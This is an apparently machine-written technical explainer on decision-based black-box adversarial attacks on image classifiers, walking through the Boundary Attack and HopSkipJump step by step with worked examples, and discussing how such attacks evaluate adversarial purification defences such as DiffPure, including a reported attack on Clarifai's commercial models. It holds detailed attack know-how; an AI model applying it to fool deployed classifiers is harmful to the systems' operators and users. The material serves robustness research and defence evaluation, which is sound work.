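# Decision-based black-box attacks and the evaluation of adversarial purification

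## Adversarial examples, purification, and what an attacker can see

A decision-based attack tries to fool a machine-learning classifier using only the labels it returns. Adversarial purification is a family of defences that clean an input before the classifier receives it. Researchers use the attacks to test the defences, and the results are easy to misread. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that take the pixel values of a picture and return one label from a fixed list.

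Decision-based attacks and adversarial purification both involve adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gives a wrong label, or a label the attacker chose. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) describe how VGG-19, an image network, might correctly recognise a tiger cat but return "bus" after a slight, specific change to the pixel values. People often cannot see such a change.

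Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual definition. Write f for the classifier, x for the original image, y for its true label and x′ for the changed image. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

f(x′) ≠ y and D(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where D measures distance and ε is a small limit. A targeted attack replaces the first condition with f(x′) = t for some label t that the attacker picked in advance. The second condition rules out trivial successes, such as swapping the photograph of a cat for one of a dog.

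An image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The decision boundary is the surface in that space where the predicted label changes. An adversarial example is within distance ε of x but on the other side of that surface.

### Measuring the change

Most papers measure how far an adversarial image is from the original using either the ℓ2 or the ℓ∞ distance. Suppose a grey image has three pixels with brightness 100, 150 and 200, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and an attacker changes them to 103, 146 and 200. The changes are 3, −4 and 0. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5. The ℓ∞ distance is the size of the largest change to any one pixel, which is 4. If the attacker had changed all three pixels by 4, the ℓ∞ distance would still be 4, but the ℓ2 distance would be about 6.9. An ℓ∞ limit therefore lets an attacker change every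 pixel by up to the limit, while an ℓ2 limit restricts the combined change across the whole image.

Researchers usually divide brightness by 255 so that it runs from 0 to 1. A limit of 8/255 therefore means that no pixel value may move by more than 8 of the 255 steps, about 3% of the range. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, sets limits of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour pictures in ten classes. Its ℓ∞ limit is 4/255 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes.

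The two CIFAR-10 limits allow quite different changes to an image, so results under one are weak evidence about results under the other. A CIFAR-10 image holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and moving each by 8/255, as the ℓ∞ limit allows, gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. The ℓ2 limit would let an attacker move a single value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids.

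The limit on changes to the input is always meant to be small enough that the true label cannot change. Croce and colleagues concede that resisting changes within this limit is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes even this "toy" version of the problem as still largely unsolved.

### How a gradient attack works

Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that is small when the network gives high probability to the right label. An attacker with access to the network's internals keeps the network fixed and adjusts the image to increase the loss. To do this, the attacker uses the gradient, which lists, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would change if that value rose slightly.

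The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of both attack and defence. Each round computes

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) ).

The attacker computes the loss L and its gradient ∇L at the current image, takes a step of size α that increases the loss, and then applies Π, which moves the result back into the allowed region if it has left it. Suppose the gradient at the three-pixel image is (0.2, −0.7, 0.01). Only the signs matter, so with a step of 3 brightness levels the image becomes 103, 147, 203. If the signs stay the same, two more steps give 109, 141, 209. Each value has then changed by 9, so if the limit is 8, Π returns the image to 108, 142, 208.

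PGD follows the gradient of the loss because the gradient of the predicted label is zero almost everywhere. The label stays constant until the image crosses the decision boundary, where it jumps to a different value.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The clustering is decent evidence of this for the networks they tried, none of which had a purifier in front. They also wrote that one can never be certain an attack has found the worst example.

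### Four kinds of access

PGD is a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the whole defended model and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, a substitute model, or both. A query is one input sent to the complete defended model and the one answer received. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) follows common practice in giving the attacker a fixed budget of queries.

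| Attack | What the attacker sees | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The whole defended model, including gradients | Gradients that point in a useful direction |
| Score-based | Class probabilities or other confidence scores | Many queries, and scores that respond to small changes |
| Decision-based, or hard-label | The final label only | Usually more queries still, and often a starting input that already gets the wrong label |
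| Transfer | A substitute model, in full | Data or queries to build the substitute, and adversarial examples that also fool the target |

Scores give an attacker much more information than labels do. Suppose a small change to the input lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.81 to 0.79. An attacker who sees scores learns that the change helped, while one who sees only labels gets "cat" both times and learns almost nothing. Labels become informative only near the decision boundary, where small changes can flip them, which is why the Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues moves along the boundary.

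*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) counts transfer attacks as a type of decision-based attack, whereas *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review, treats the two as separate categories, as the table does.

An attacker's access to the model is separate from their knowledge of the defence. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, and it can be of any of the four kinds. Carlini and colleagues insist that evaluators assume an adaptive attacker. They invoke Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system must stay secure even when its workings are public. A defender may keep fresh random numbers secret, but not the algorithm. So an attacker who sees only labels may still know exactly which purifier the defender uses.

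### What a purifier does

The best-known alternative to purification is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples. Purification leaves the classifier f unchanged and applies a transformation g to its input, so the defended model returns f(g(x)) instead of f(x). This notation follows *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017). An attack succeeds if f(g(x′)) ≠ y. The limit ε applies to x′, the image the attacker submits, not to g(x′). The attacker therefore benefits if g amplifies small differences between inputs.

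Compression filters are the simplest purifiers. Guo and colleagues tried JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, which keeps only a few brightness levels. A simple 3-bit version keeps 8 levels by grouping the original 256 into bands of 32. This removes the perturbation in the PGD example above, because 100 and 108 fall into the same band, as do 150 and 142, and 200 and 208. But raising a pixel from 126 to 128 moves it into the next band, and the filter turns that change of 2 into a change of 32. An attacker who knows where the bands lie can target such pixels.

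A second approach uses a generative model, a network that has learnt to produce realistic images. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained a generator G that turns a short list of numbers z into an image. Given an input x, their purifier searches from several random starting points for the z that makes ‖G(z) − x‖² as small as possible, then gives the classifier G(z) in place of x. The defence relies on a generator trained on clean images being unable to reproduce the attacker's pattern, which is only partly true. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) showed that adversarial examples exist even among the images the generator can produce. Those examples failed against the real Defense-GAN because its search is imperfect and tends to return a different image. A second attack, which accounted for the search by approximating its gradient, partly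 succeeded, cutting the defended model's accuracy to about 55% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

Diffusion purifiers now get most of the attention. A diffusion model is a generative model that learns to turn noise into images by removing the noise a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which works in two stages. It first mixes the input with random noise:

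x_noisy = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · noise,

where α lies between 0 and 1 and the noise follows a standard bell curve. It then runs the diffusion model's denoising process from that point back to a clean-looking image, which goes to the classifier. With α = 0.9, to take one value, the image shrinks to 95% of its strength and the noise has a typical size of 0.32. Diffusion models usually put pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, where a change of 8/255 comes to about 0.06, so the noise is some five times larger than anything the attacker added.

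Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images become harder to tell apart as one adds more noise. Noise also erases the features that identify an image's class, so the designer has to add enough to remove the attack but not so much that it erases those features.

A purified image differs from the original. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purification seldom reverses the attacker's change and more often smooths it away. It also found that compression filters barely change a clean image, while diffusion purifiers change it noticeably. DiffPure also draws new noise on every run, so the same image sent twice can get two different labels.

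### Robust accuracy, and why it is an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under every allowed change, and having to account for every change makes it hard to compute. Croce and colleagues note that exact computation is intractable in general, and that for the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits it is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Evaluators therefore run an attack and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly.

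Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly and an attack finds adversarial examples for 300 of those. The evaluator reports a robust accuracy of 60%, which is an upper bound on the true figure. Anyone can confirm the 300 failures by submitting the changed images and checking the labels, and no later attack can reverse them. The attack's failure on the other 600 images doesn't prove that the model is robust on them, because a better attack might break some or all of them.

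A search that finds no failures may be only weak evidence that none exist. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases, which a million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing. Attacks search far more efficiently, but they don't guarantee finding a failure either, and *Contract And Conquer* (2026) describes this as a weakness of known black-box methods. Some methods prove lower bounds on robust accuracy, but these bounds are often well below the true value, especially for models that weren't trained to be verified this way.

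In practice, evaluators combine attacks and count a defence as failing on an image if any attack succeeds. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of three gradient attacks and one score-based attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the most robust CIFAR-10 model on that leaderboard, among entries up to 2024, at 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy for the 8/255 limit. RobustBench does not admit randomised defences, because standard attacks are much less reliable against them. This excludes DiffPure and similar defences, but papers on purifiers still often report AutoAttack figures. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which proposes a new purifier, notes that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion-based defences, but uses it so that its results can be compared with those of adversarial training.

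The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the choice of attack. Lin, Guo and colleagues (*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, 2026) placed a diffusion purifier in front of an AI agent that picks products from web pages, and let attackers make visible changes of up to 64/255 to one product photo. The agent chose correctly on 87.5% of the pages when attackers knew its model but not the purifier, and on 57.5% when they optimised their changes through the purifier. Lin and colleagues call the 57.5% an upper bound.

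High robust accuracy can mean that a purifier is strong or that the attack on it was weak. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, ran PGD against DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Robust accuracy was 74.38% with gradients from the method DiffPure's designers had used, but 46.84% with gradients from a simplified copy of the denoising process. The purifier was the same in both runs, so more than 27 points of its apparent strength had come from poor gradients. When adversarial examples exist but a model's gradients do not help an attacker find them, the problem is called gradient masking. A decision-based attack is an obvious second test because it needs no gradient from inside the model.

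## The Boundary Attack, step by step

Brendel and colleagues released the Boundary Attack in December 2017 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2018. The attack starts from an image that already gets a wrong label, usually one that looks nothing like the original, and moves towards the original while the label stays wrong. PGD instead starts at the original image and moves outwards until the label changes.

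Label-only attacks existed before then, but none worked well on large photographs. Some attackers trained a substitute model on labels collected from the target, a method that had succeeded on simple images such as MNIST digits. Others picked a random direction and moved away from the original image in a straight line until the label changed. This altered the image by orders of magnitude more than gradient attacks did.

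To run the Boundary Attack, an attacker must be able to submit any image and read its label, and must have one image that already gets a wrong label. If the target includes a purifier, the attack runs on the whole defended model the same way as on a bare classifier.

### Keeping and rejecting random steps

An untargeted attack, where any wrong label will do, starts from noise. The attacker draws every pixel value at random between 0 and 255, and draws again if the classifier returns the original image's true label. A targeted attack starts from any picture that the model already assigns to the target class. To get a photograph of a cat labelled "dalmatian", the attacker starts from a photograph of a dalmatian.

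Starting from the original and adding random noise would be much less useful. Dong, Su and colleagues (2019) point out in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* that deep networks generally resist random noise, so a random step from the original rarely changes the label. The attacker would keep getting the same answer and learn nothing about which direction to move.

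Brendel and colleagues call any image "adversarial" if it meets the attacker's condition on the label, however far it is from the original. In that looser sense the noise image and the dalmatian are both adversarial from the start. With x for the original and x′ for the current image, the simplest version of the algorithm is:

```
x' = a starting image that is adversarial
repeat until the step budget runs out:
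    draw a random step η
    if x' + η is adversarial:
        x' = x' + η
    otherwise:
        leave x' as it is
return x'
```

The current image is always adversarial, so the attacker can stop at any time and keep it. The condition in the fourth line can be any yes-or-no test. Brendel and colleagues mention testing whether the true label has dropped out of the model's top k guesses or, for speech recognition, whether the transcript contains enough wrong words. The algorithm also accepts every label without checking it, which is safe only if the model always returns the same label for the same image.

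PGD looks for an adversarial example within a fixed limit on the size of the change, whereas the Boundary Attack has no limit and makes the change as small as it can. One run therefore gives a result for every ℓ2 limit. If the attack ends at a distance of 0.4 from the original image, the model has failed on that image under a limit of 0.5, but the attack has found no failure under a limit of 0.3.

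### How the attack proposes a step

If the random steps had no preferred direction, the image would wander without getting closer to the original. Brendel and colleagues therefore want each step η to be as random as possible while meeting three constraints. Here, d(x, x′) is the ℓ2 distance between the original and the current image.

1. The new image must be a valid picture, so every pixel value stays in range: x′ᵢ + ηᵢ ∈ [0, 255].
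2. The step has a set length relative to the current distance: ‖η‖₂ = δ · d(x, x′).
3. The step reduces the distance by a set fraction: d(x, x′) − d(x, x′ + η) = ε · d(x, x′).

Here ε is the fraction of the distance that one step removes, not the limit on the total change. (The paper's pseudocode defines d as the squared distance. The constraints only make sense with the plain distance.)

Because δ and ε are fractions of the current distance to the original, the steps shrink as the image approaches it. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, an image at distance 10 moves by a step of length 1 and ends at distance 9.9. At distance 1, the step has length 0.1.

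It is hard to draw steps that satisfy all three constraints exactly, so the attack uses an approximation. It first draws an independent random number for each pixel value from a standard bell curve, scales the list to the right length, and clips any pixel value that is out of range. It then projects the result onto the sphere that is centred on the original and passes through the current image, so this part of the move does not change the distance to the original. Finally, it moves the image a small distance straight towards the original. When δ and ε are small and the image has many pixels, the total step has about the length the second constraint requires.

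THU-ML's *Source code for ares.attack.boundary*, an independent version in Python, makes the geometry explicit. The code removes from the random draw whatever part of it lies along the line to the original, leaving a step at right angles to that line, and scales this to length δ · d. By Pythagoras the image is now at distance d√(1 + δ²), slightly too far out. Dividing by √(1 + δ²) puts it back on the sphere:

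sideways point = x + (x′ − x + η) / √(1 + δ²).

Clipping pixel values can push the image off the sphere again, so the code lengthens or shortens the inward move to compensate.

### A worked example in two dimensions

In this example, an image has only two pixel values, with no limits on brightness. The original is at (0, 0). Inputs whose first coordinate is above 6 are adversarial, so the decision boundary is the vertical line where that coordinate equals 6. The attack has reached the boundary at (6, 8), a distance of √(36 + 64) = 10 from the original.

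Take δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01. The line from the original to the current point has direction (0.6, 0.8), and the two perpendicular directions are (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6). Suppose the random draw gives the first. A step of length 1 leads to (6.8, 7.4), at distance 10.05. Rescaling to distance 10 gives (6.77, 7.36), and moving 1% closer to the original gives about (6.70, 7.29), at distance 9.9. The first coordinate is above 6, so the label is still wrong and the attack accepts the point.

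If the draw had given the opposite direction, the step would have led to (5.2, 8.6), or (5.17, 8.56) after rescaling. The classifier returns the correct label on that side of the boundary, so the attack would have stayed at (6, 8) and drawn another direction.

The closest point the attack can reach is (6, 0), at distance 6. The attacker can't see the line, but the walk drifts towards (6, 0) because only steps down the line let the image move inwards.

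In this example, ε = 0.01 is too small. From the sideways point (6.77, 7.36), the attack could have moved up to 11% of the way to the original before crossing the boundary. An ε of 0.2 would have been too large, because every proposal from (6, 8) would have failed.

### How the step sizes adapt

The right δ and ε depend on the shape of the boundary nearby, so the attack adjusts both as it goes. It tests the sideways point first. It makes the inward move and tests again only if that point is adversarial, so each proposal takes one or two queries.

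The attack adjusts δ according to how often sideways steps stay adversarial. If the current image is almost on the boundary and the boundary nearby is flat, about half of all short sideways steps should stay adversarial. This is because a random draw is as likely to produce any given step as its exact opposite, and one of the two ends on the adversarial side, as with (6.77, 7.36) and (5.17, 8.56). The attack reduces δ if the share is much lower, because the steps are then so long that the boundary no longer looks flat or the sphere has curved away from the adversarial region. It increases δ if the share is close to half or higher, since longer steps make faster progress.

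The attack adjusts ε according to how often the inward move also succeeds. It increases ε when the success rate is above a threshold and decreases it when the rate is below; Brendel and colleagues give 25% as an example. With a very small ε, the move would succeed almost every time but would hardly bring the image closer to the original.

The maximum ε depends on the angle between the boundary and the line to the original. In the two-dimensional example, a sideways step of length 0.1 from (6, 8) lets the attack move inwards by up to 1.3%. From (6, 1), close to the best point, the same step allows only 0.26%, because the sideways direction is almost parallel to the boundary and the step takes the point only slightly past it. At (6, 0), the attack can get no closer. A sideways step of length 1 from there leads to (5.92, 0.99) or (5.92, −0.99) after rescaling, and the model classifies both points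 correctly.

The attack has converged when ε approaches zero. Foolbox, a Python attack library with the reference implementation, starts both step sizes at 0.01 and multiplies or divides them by 1.5 at each adjustment. It stops when the inward step falls below 0.0000001, or after 25,000 steps by default. Brendel and colleagues used a far larger budget, so an evaluator who keeps the default may well stop the attack long before it converges.

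### Why progress is slow in 150,000 dimensions

A network such as ResNet-50 takes colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 values per image. Random steps behave very differently in that many dimensions than in only a few.

A random step is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the line between the current image and the original. Its component along that line, or along any other direction fixed in advance, is typically about 1/√150,000 of its length, or 0.26%. A step at right angles to the line makes the distance longer, so purely random steps hardly ever bring the image closer. Dong and colleagues proved a bound on this. If the random numbers have variance σ² for every one of n pixel values, the chance that a step reduces the distance d is at most

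4d² / (σ²n²).

For a given σ, the attacker would need on the order of n² draws for one success. The Boundary Attack avoids this by adding the inward move deliberately instead of relying on chance.

The inward move does not help with choosing a sideways direction. In 150,000 dimensions there are countless sideways directions, almost all of them nearly parallel to the boundary, whereas in two dimensions there are only two, and one of them is right.

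In a version of the worked example with 150,000 coordinates, the original is again at zero, inputs with first coordinate above 6 are adversarial, and the current image is on the boundary at distance 10. A sideways step of length 1 changes the first coordinate by only about 0.002 in either direction, compared with 0.8 in two dimensions. Rescaling the image back onto the sphere lowers the first coordinate by 0.03, far more than the step could have raised it. Almost every step of length 1 therefore fails, and the attack has to reduce δ.

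With steps of length 0.02, rescaling moves the image only about 0.00001 towards the boundary, while the random part moves it about 0.00004 towards or away from it, so about 39% of sideways steps succeed. But even if the attack always moved inwards by exactly the right amount, the distance would fall by only about 0.00002 per proposal on average. At that rate, reducing it from 10 to 6 would take more than 200,000 proposals, and the rate drops as the image gets closer.

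Real networks have curved boundaries, so this is only a rough estimate of the number of queries. Brendel and colleagues were surprised that such simple random steps work at all, and took it as a sign of how brittle image classifiers are.

### The 2017 experiments

Brendel and colleagues tested the attack on undefended networks for three datasets. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used nine-layer networks from earlier work and 1,000 images per dataset. For ImageNet, they used 250 images and the standard networks VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3.

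Brendel et al. compared the Boundary Attack with three gradient attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once and moves along it until the label changes. DeepFool repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and steps to the nearest class boundary. The Carlini & Wagner attack is a slower, more thorough gradient search, which they ran with default settings.

The score for each attack is the median, over all images, of the mean squared change per pixel value:

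score = median of (1/N) · ‖x′ − x‖₂²,

where N is the number of pixel values and brightness runs from 0 to 1. Lower scores mean smaller changes and so a stronger attack. The untargeted scores were:

| Attack | MNIST (×10⁻³) | CIFAR-10 (×10⁻⁶) | VGG-19 (×10⁻⁷) | ResNet-50 (×10⁻⁷) | Inception-v3 (×10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 9.7 |
| DeepFool | 4.3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
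| Carlini & Wagner | 2.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

The Boundary Attack had the best score on CIFAR-10 and the second best on the other four networks. The scores are squared ℓ2 distances, so they exaggerate the gaps between attacks. On MNIST, where the Boundary Attack did worst relative to the leader, its score was 64% higher than that of Carlini & Wagner, but its ℓ2 distance was only 28% larger. In a later summary, Brendel and colleagues reported that the attack's median change was within a factor of two of the best attack's in every case.

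These changes are very small. The CIFAR-10 score corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of about 0.13, well within RobustBench's limit of 0.5. The ResNet-50 score corresponds to a typical change of 0.08 brightness levels on a scale of 0 to 255. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so saving the adversarial example as one would round away most of the change. An attacker who needs an ordinary image file would have to stop the attack earlier, while the change is still larger.

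Brendel and colleagues compared the targeted Boundary Attack only with the Carlini & Wagner attack. The target was the label after the true one in the list for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a random label for ImageNet.

| Attack | MNIST (×10⁻³) | CIFAR-10 (×10⁻⁵) | VGG-19 (×10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini & Wagner | 4.8 | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| Boundary Attack | 6.5 | 3.3 | 9.9 |

The Boundary Attack did worse on all three, with distances 5% to 32% larger. Targeted attacks were also harder in absolute terms. On VGG-19, the Boundary Attack's median distance was nearly six times as large for targeted attacks as for untargeted ones.

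The attack matched the gradient methods only by using far more computation. Averaged over 20 images on ResNet-50, DeepFool needed about 7 forward passes (one prediction each) and 37 backward passes (one gradient each) per image. Carlini & Wagner needed 16,000 of each. The Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million forward passes and no backward passes.

Most of those queries go into improvements people can't see. Brendel and colleagues show one untargeted run in detail. The last column of the table below converts their figures into the typical change to a pixel value on a 0 to 255 scale.

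| Queries so far | Mean squared change | Typical change in brightness levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 95 |
| 1,053 | 0.0080 | 23 |
| 5,601 | 0.000077 | 2.2 |
| 42,213 | 0.0000061 | 0.6 |
| 200,667 | 0.0000012 | 0.3 |

The first 5,600 queries cut the distance by a factor of more than 40, and the next 195,000 cut it by another factor of eight. In a targeted run that started from an image of a dalmatian and moved towards one of a tiger cat, people could clearly recognise the cat and saw no trace of the dog after about 10,000 queries, but the network still classified the image as a dalmatian. The run continued to 416,094 queries.

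So the number of queries needed depends heavily on what the attacker wants. Someone trying to fool a deployed system may be satisfied after several thousand. An evaluator who wants to know how close the nearest adversarial example is has to run the attack much longer, because stopping early makes the model look more robust than it is.

The experiments show that an attack using only labels can find changes about as small as those that 2017 gradient attacks found on ordinary networks. The attack also broke defensive distillation, a training method that masks gradients. This was the only defence in the paper, so none of the networks had a purifier.

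### An attack on a commercial service

Brendel and colleagues also attacked two models that the company Clarifai offered over the internet. One recognised more than 500 brands and the other more than 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returned confidence scores with its answers, but the researchers gave the attack only the top name. They cropped the photographs to 100 × 100 pixels and made sure that Clarifai identified each one correctly. An attack succeeded if Clarifai then reported a different name or none.

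Brendel and colleagues present five adversarial examples for each model. Clarifai found no logo in four of the five brand images and labelled the fifth "Warner Brothers". For some images, including the Shell and SAP logos, the mean squared change was around 10⁻⁷, as small as on ImageNet. For most it was between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², which they describe as slightly noticeable noise in some cases. This range corresponds to a typical change of 8 to 25 brightness levels out of 255, well above the limits researchers usually set.

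The test showed that the attack works on a system whose design and training data the attacker doesn't know. It is weaker evidence of how vulnerable Clarifai was, because the researchers chose the images and reported no success rate. They found the Clarifai models harder to attack than the ImageNet networks but did not explain why.

### Distance, queries and local minima

The sphere and the inward move both rely on straight-line distance, so the attack minimises only ℓ2 distance. THU-ML's code stops with an error if the user asks for another measure. An evaluator can still measure the ℓ∞ size of the final change, but a failure to meet an ℓ∞ limit would be little evidence of robustness, because the attack doesn't minimise ℓ∞ distance.

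The number of queries is a more serious obstacle. *Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) tested targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with 1,000 ImageNet images and up to 15,000 queries per image. An attack succeeded if the ℓ2 distance fell below 25.89, a fairly generous limit that allows a typical change of about 13 brightness levels. The Boundary Attack succeeded on 10% of images after 2,500 queries, 25% after 10,000 and only 33% after 15,000. The other older methods did worse, with 9% for a PGD transfer attack and 7% and 0% for two other label-only methods.

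Brunner and colleagues attribute the Boundary Attack's inefficiency to how it samples its steps. The attack changes every pixel value independently, while neighbouring pixels in natural images tend to have similar colours. The proposals therefore look like fine-grained noise, which many defences filter out. If a purifier removes most of this noise before the classifier receives the image, many proposals will have almost no effect on the label, but the attack will still use queries to test them.

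The attack becomes competitive with enough queries. Dong and colleagues ran it on SphereFace, a face-recognition model, to make the model fail to recognise a face. After 1,000 queries, the attack's distortion was 0.023, about twice that of another method, which estimates gradients from labels. After 100,000 queries, its distortion was 0.000019, about a quarter of the other method's.

That many queries are hard to run against a slow purifier. At one second per query, 1.2 million queries for one image would take about two weeks. Later methods such as Chen and colleagues' HopSkipJumpAttack need far fewer queries, although *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) still describes the Boundary Attack alongside it.

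A run can converge without finding the closest adversarial example. Because the attack only makes small moves, it can settle in a local minimum, where no small step leads closer to the original image even though a closer point exists elsewhere on the boundary. When Brendel and colleagues ran the attack ten times on the same image, it ended in one of two places. Five runs finished with scores between 4.4 × 10⁻⁸ and 4.8 × 10⁻⁸, and the other five between 9.8 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.0 × 10⁻⁷. They call the attack very stable with respect to the starting point, which is fair given how small all ten changes were. But the distance in the worse group was almost 50% larger than in the better one, enough to change the verdict on an image near the limit.

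*BOSH* (2019) found the same problem in Sign-OPT, another decision-based attack. From about 400 random starting points for one MNIST image, Sign-OPT's final distances ranged from 1.36 to 1.55, a wider spread than *BOSH* found for the Carlini & Wagner attack. *BOSH* attributes the wider spread to decision-based attacks moving only along the boundary, while gradient attacks can also move through the regions on either side. The simplest remedy is to run the attack from several starting points and keep the closest result, which multiplies the number of queries by the number of starts.

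## Later attacks that need fewer queries

The Boundary Attack makes little use of most of its queries because it discards every rejected step, even though the label shows which side of the boundary the step led to. In the two-dimensional example, the step from (6, 8) to (5.2, 8.6) failed, which is good evidence that the opposite step would succeed. Combining the results of a hundred such steps gives a rough idea of which way the boundary faces.

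Chen and colleagues designed HopSkipJump to use all of those labels. Later attacks need even fewer queries because they start from a better guess, use gradients from another model, or search a much smaller set of directions.

### HopSkipJump

HopSkipJump works in rounds. Each round starts with an adversarial image that may be some way past the decision boundary, and a binary search moves it close to the boundary. The search tests the image halfway along the line to the original, keeps the half with one adversarial end and one non-adversarial end, and repeats. For a CIFAR-10 image and ℓ2 distance, about 18 queries narrow the crossing point to a segment shorter than 1/170,000 of the line. The attack continues from the adversarial end of that segment.

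The next part of the round estimates a gradient. Let S be the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the true class, so that S is positive for adversarial images and zero on the boundary. The attacker can't see S, but the label reveals its sign. Write φ = +1 for an adversarial image and φ = −1 for any other. From the boundary point xₜ, the attack draws B random directions u₁, …, u_B of length 1, submits an image a tiny distance δ away in each direction, and computes

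estimate = (1/B) · Σ φ(xₜ + δ · u_b) · u_b.

The attack averages the directions after reversing those that lead to the correct label.

In the two-dimensional example, the true gradient at (6, 8) points along (1, 0), straight across the boundary. Suppose the attack draws the directions (0.8, −0.6), (−0.6, −0.8) and (−0.96, 0.28), and only the first gives a wrong label. Reversing the other two and averaging all three gives (0.79, −0.03), which is within two degrees of the true direction. The Boundary Attack would have gained no information from two of these three queries.

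The attack then takes a long step in the estimated direction. In round t, the step length starts at the current distance to the original divided by √t, and the attack halves it until the new image is adversarial. In the example, a step of length 10 leads to about (15.99, 7.66), well inside the adversarial region. A binary search between this point and the original then finds the boundary at (6, 2.87). This round cuts the distance from 10 to 6.65, while a successful Boundary Attack proposal cut it by 1%.

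Two dimensions flatter the method. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, derive how well such an estimate lines up with the true gradient in n dimensions when the random directions are at right angles to each other, as they very nearly are when n is large. The mean squared cosine of the angle is

(2(B − 1)/π + 1) / n.

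With B = 100, the typical cosine is 0.14 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.02 for an image of 224 × 224 pixels. These values are eight times the cosine for a single random direction, but the angle is still close to 90°. HopSkipJump uses 100√t directions in round t, so 1,000 queries allow only about five rounds on CIFAR-10.

The binary search never lands exactly on the boundary. If the image is slightly too far inside the adversarial region, most of the tiny displacements give +1, and the average consists mainly of random directions that carry no information. HopSkipJump therefore subtracts the mean label, or baseline, from each label before averaging (and divides by B − 1 instead of B). If 90 of 100 labels are +1 and 10 are −1, the mean is 0.8, so the weights become 0.2 and −1.8, and the 10 rare labels count for as much in total as the 90 common ones. Chen and colleagues prove that this lowers the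 variance of the estimate whenever the labels are uneven enough.

They also prove that the estimate is asymptotically unbiased, meaning that as δ shrinks to zero, its average over all possible draws approaches the direction of the true gradient of S. The theorem does not bound the error of an estimate from a single batch of 100 directions. It assumes that the same image always gets the same label, that xₜ is exactly on the boundary, and that the gradient of S is nonzero and changes gradually nearby. A purifier that sorts brightness into bands violates the gradient assumption, because S is then flat within each band and jumps at its edges.

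A separate theorem shows that the whole procedure converges to a point where the line to the original meets the boundary at a right angle, if the attacker has the true gradient. This point may be only a local minimum, as with the Boundary Attack.

### How much HopSkipJump saves

HopSkipJump also has a version for ℓ∞ distance. It steps along the sign of the estimated gradient, as PGD does, and its binary search limits the change to each pixel value instead of blending two images. Chen and colleagues ran untargeted versions of both attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and an undefended 20-layer ResNet. The median distances were:

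| Queries | Boundary Attack, ℓ2 | HopSkipJump, ℓ2 | Boundary Attack, ℓ∞ | HopSkipJump, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.78 | 0.56 | 0.127 | 0.023 |
| 5,000 | 2.34 | 0.21 | 0.105 | 0.008 |
| 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.019 | 0.005 |

After 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median ℓ2 distance was a fifth of the Boundary Attack's. HopSkipJump's median was still above RobustBench's limit of 0.5, so an evaluator who stopped there would have counted at least half of the images as robust, even though the network had no defence. Under ℓ∞, about 70% of HopSkipJump's adversarial examples were within 8/255 after 1,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to reach the same percentage.

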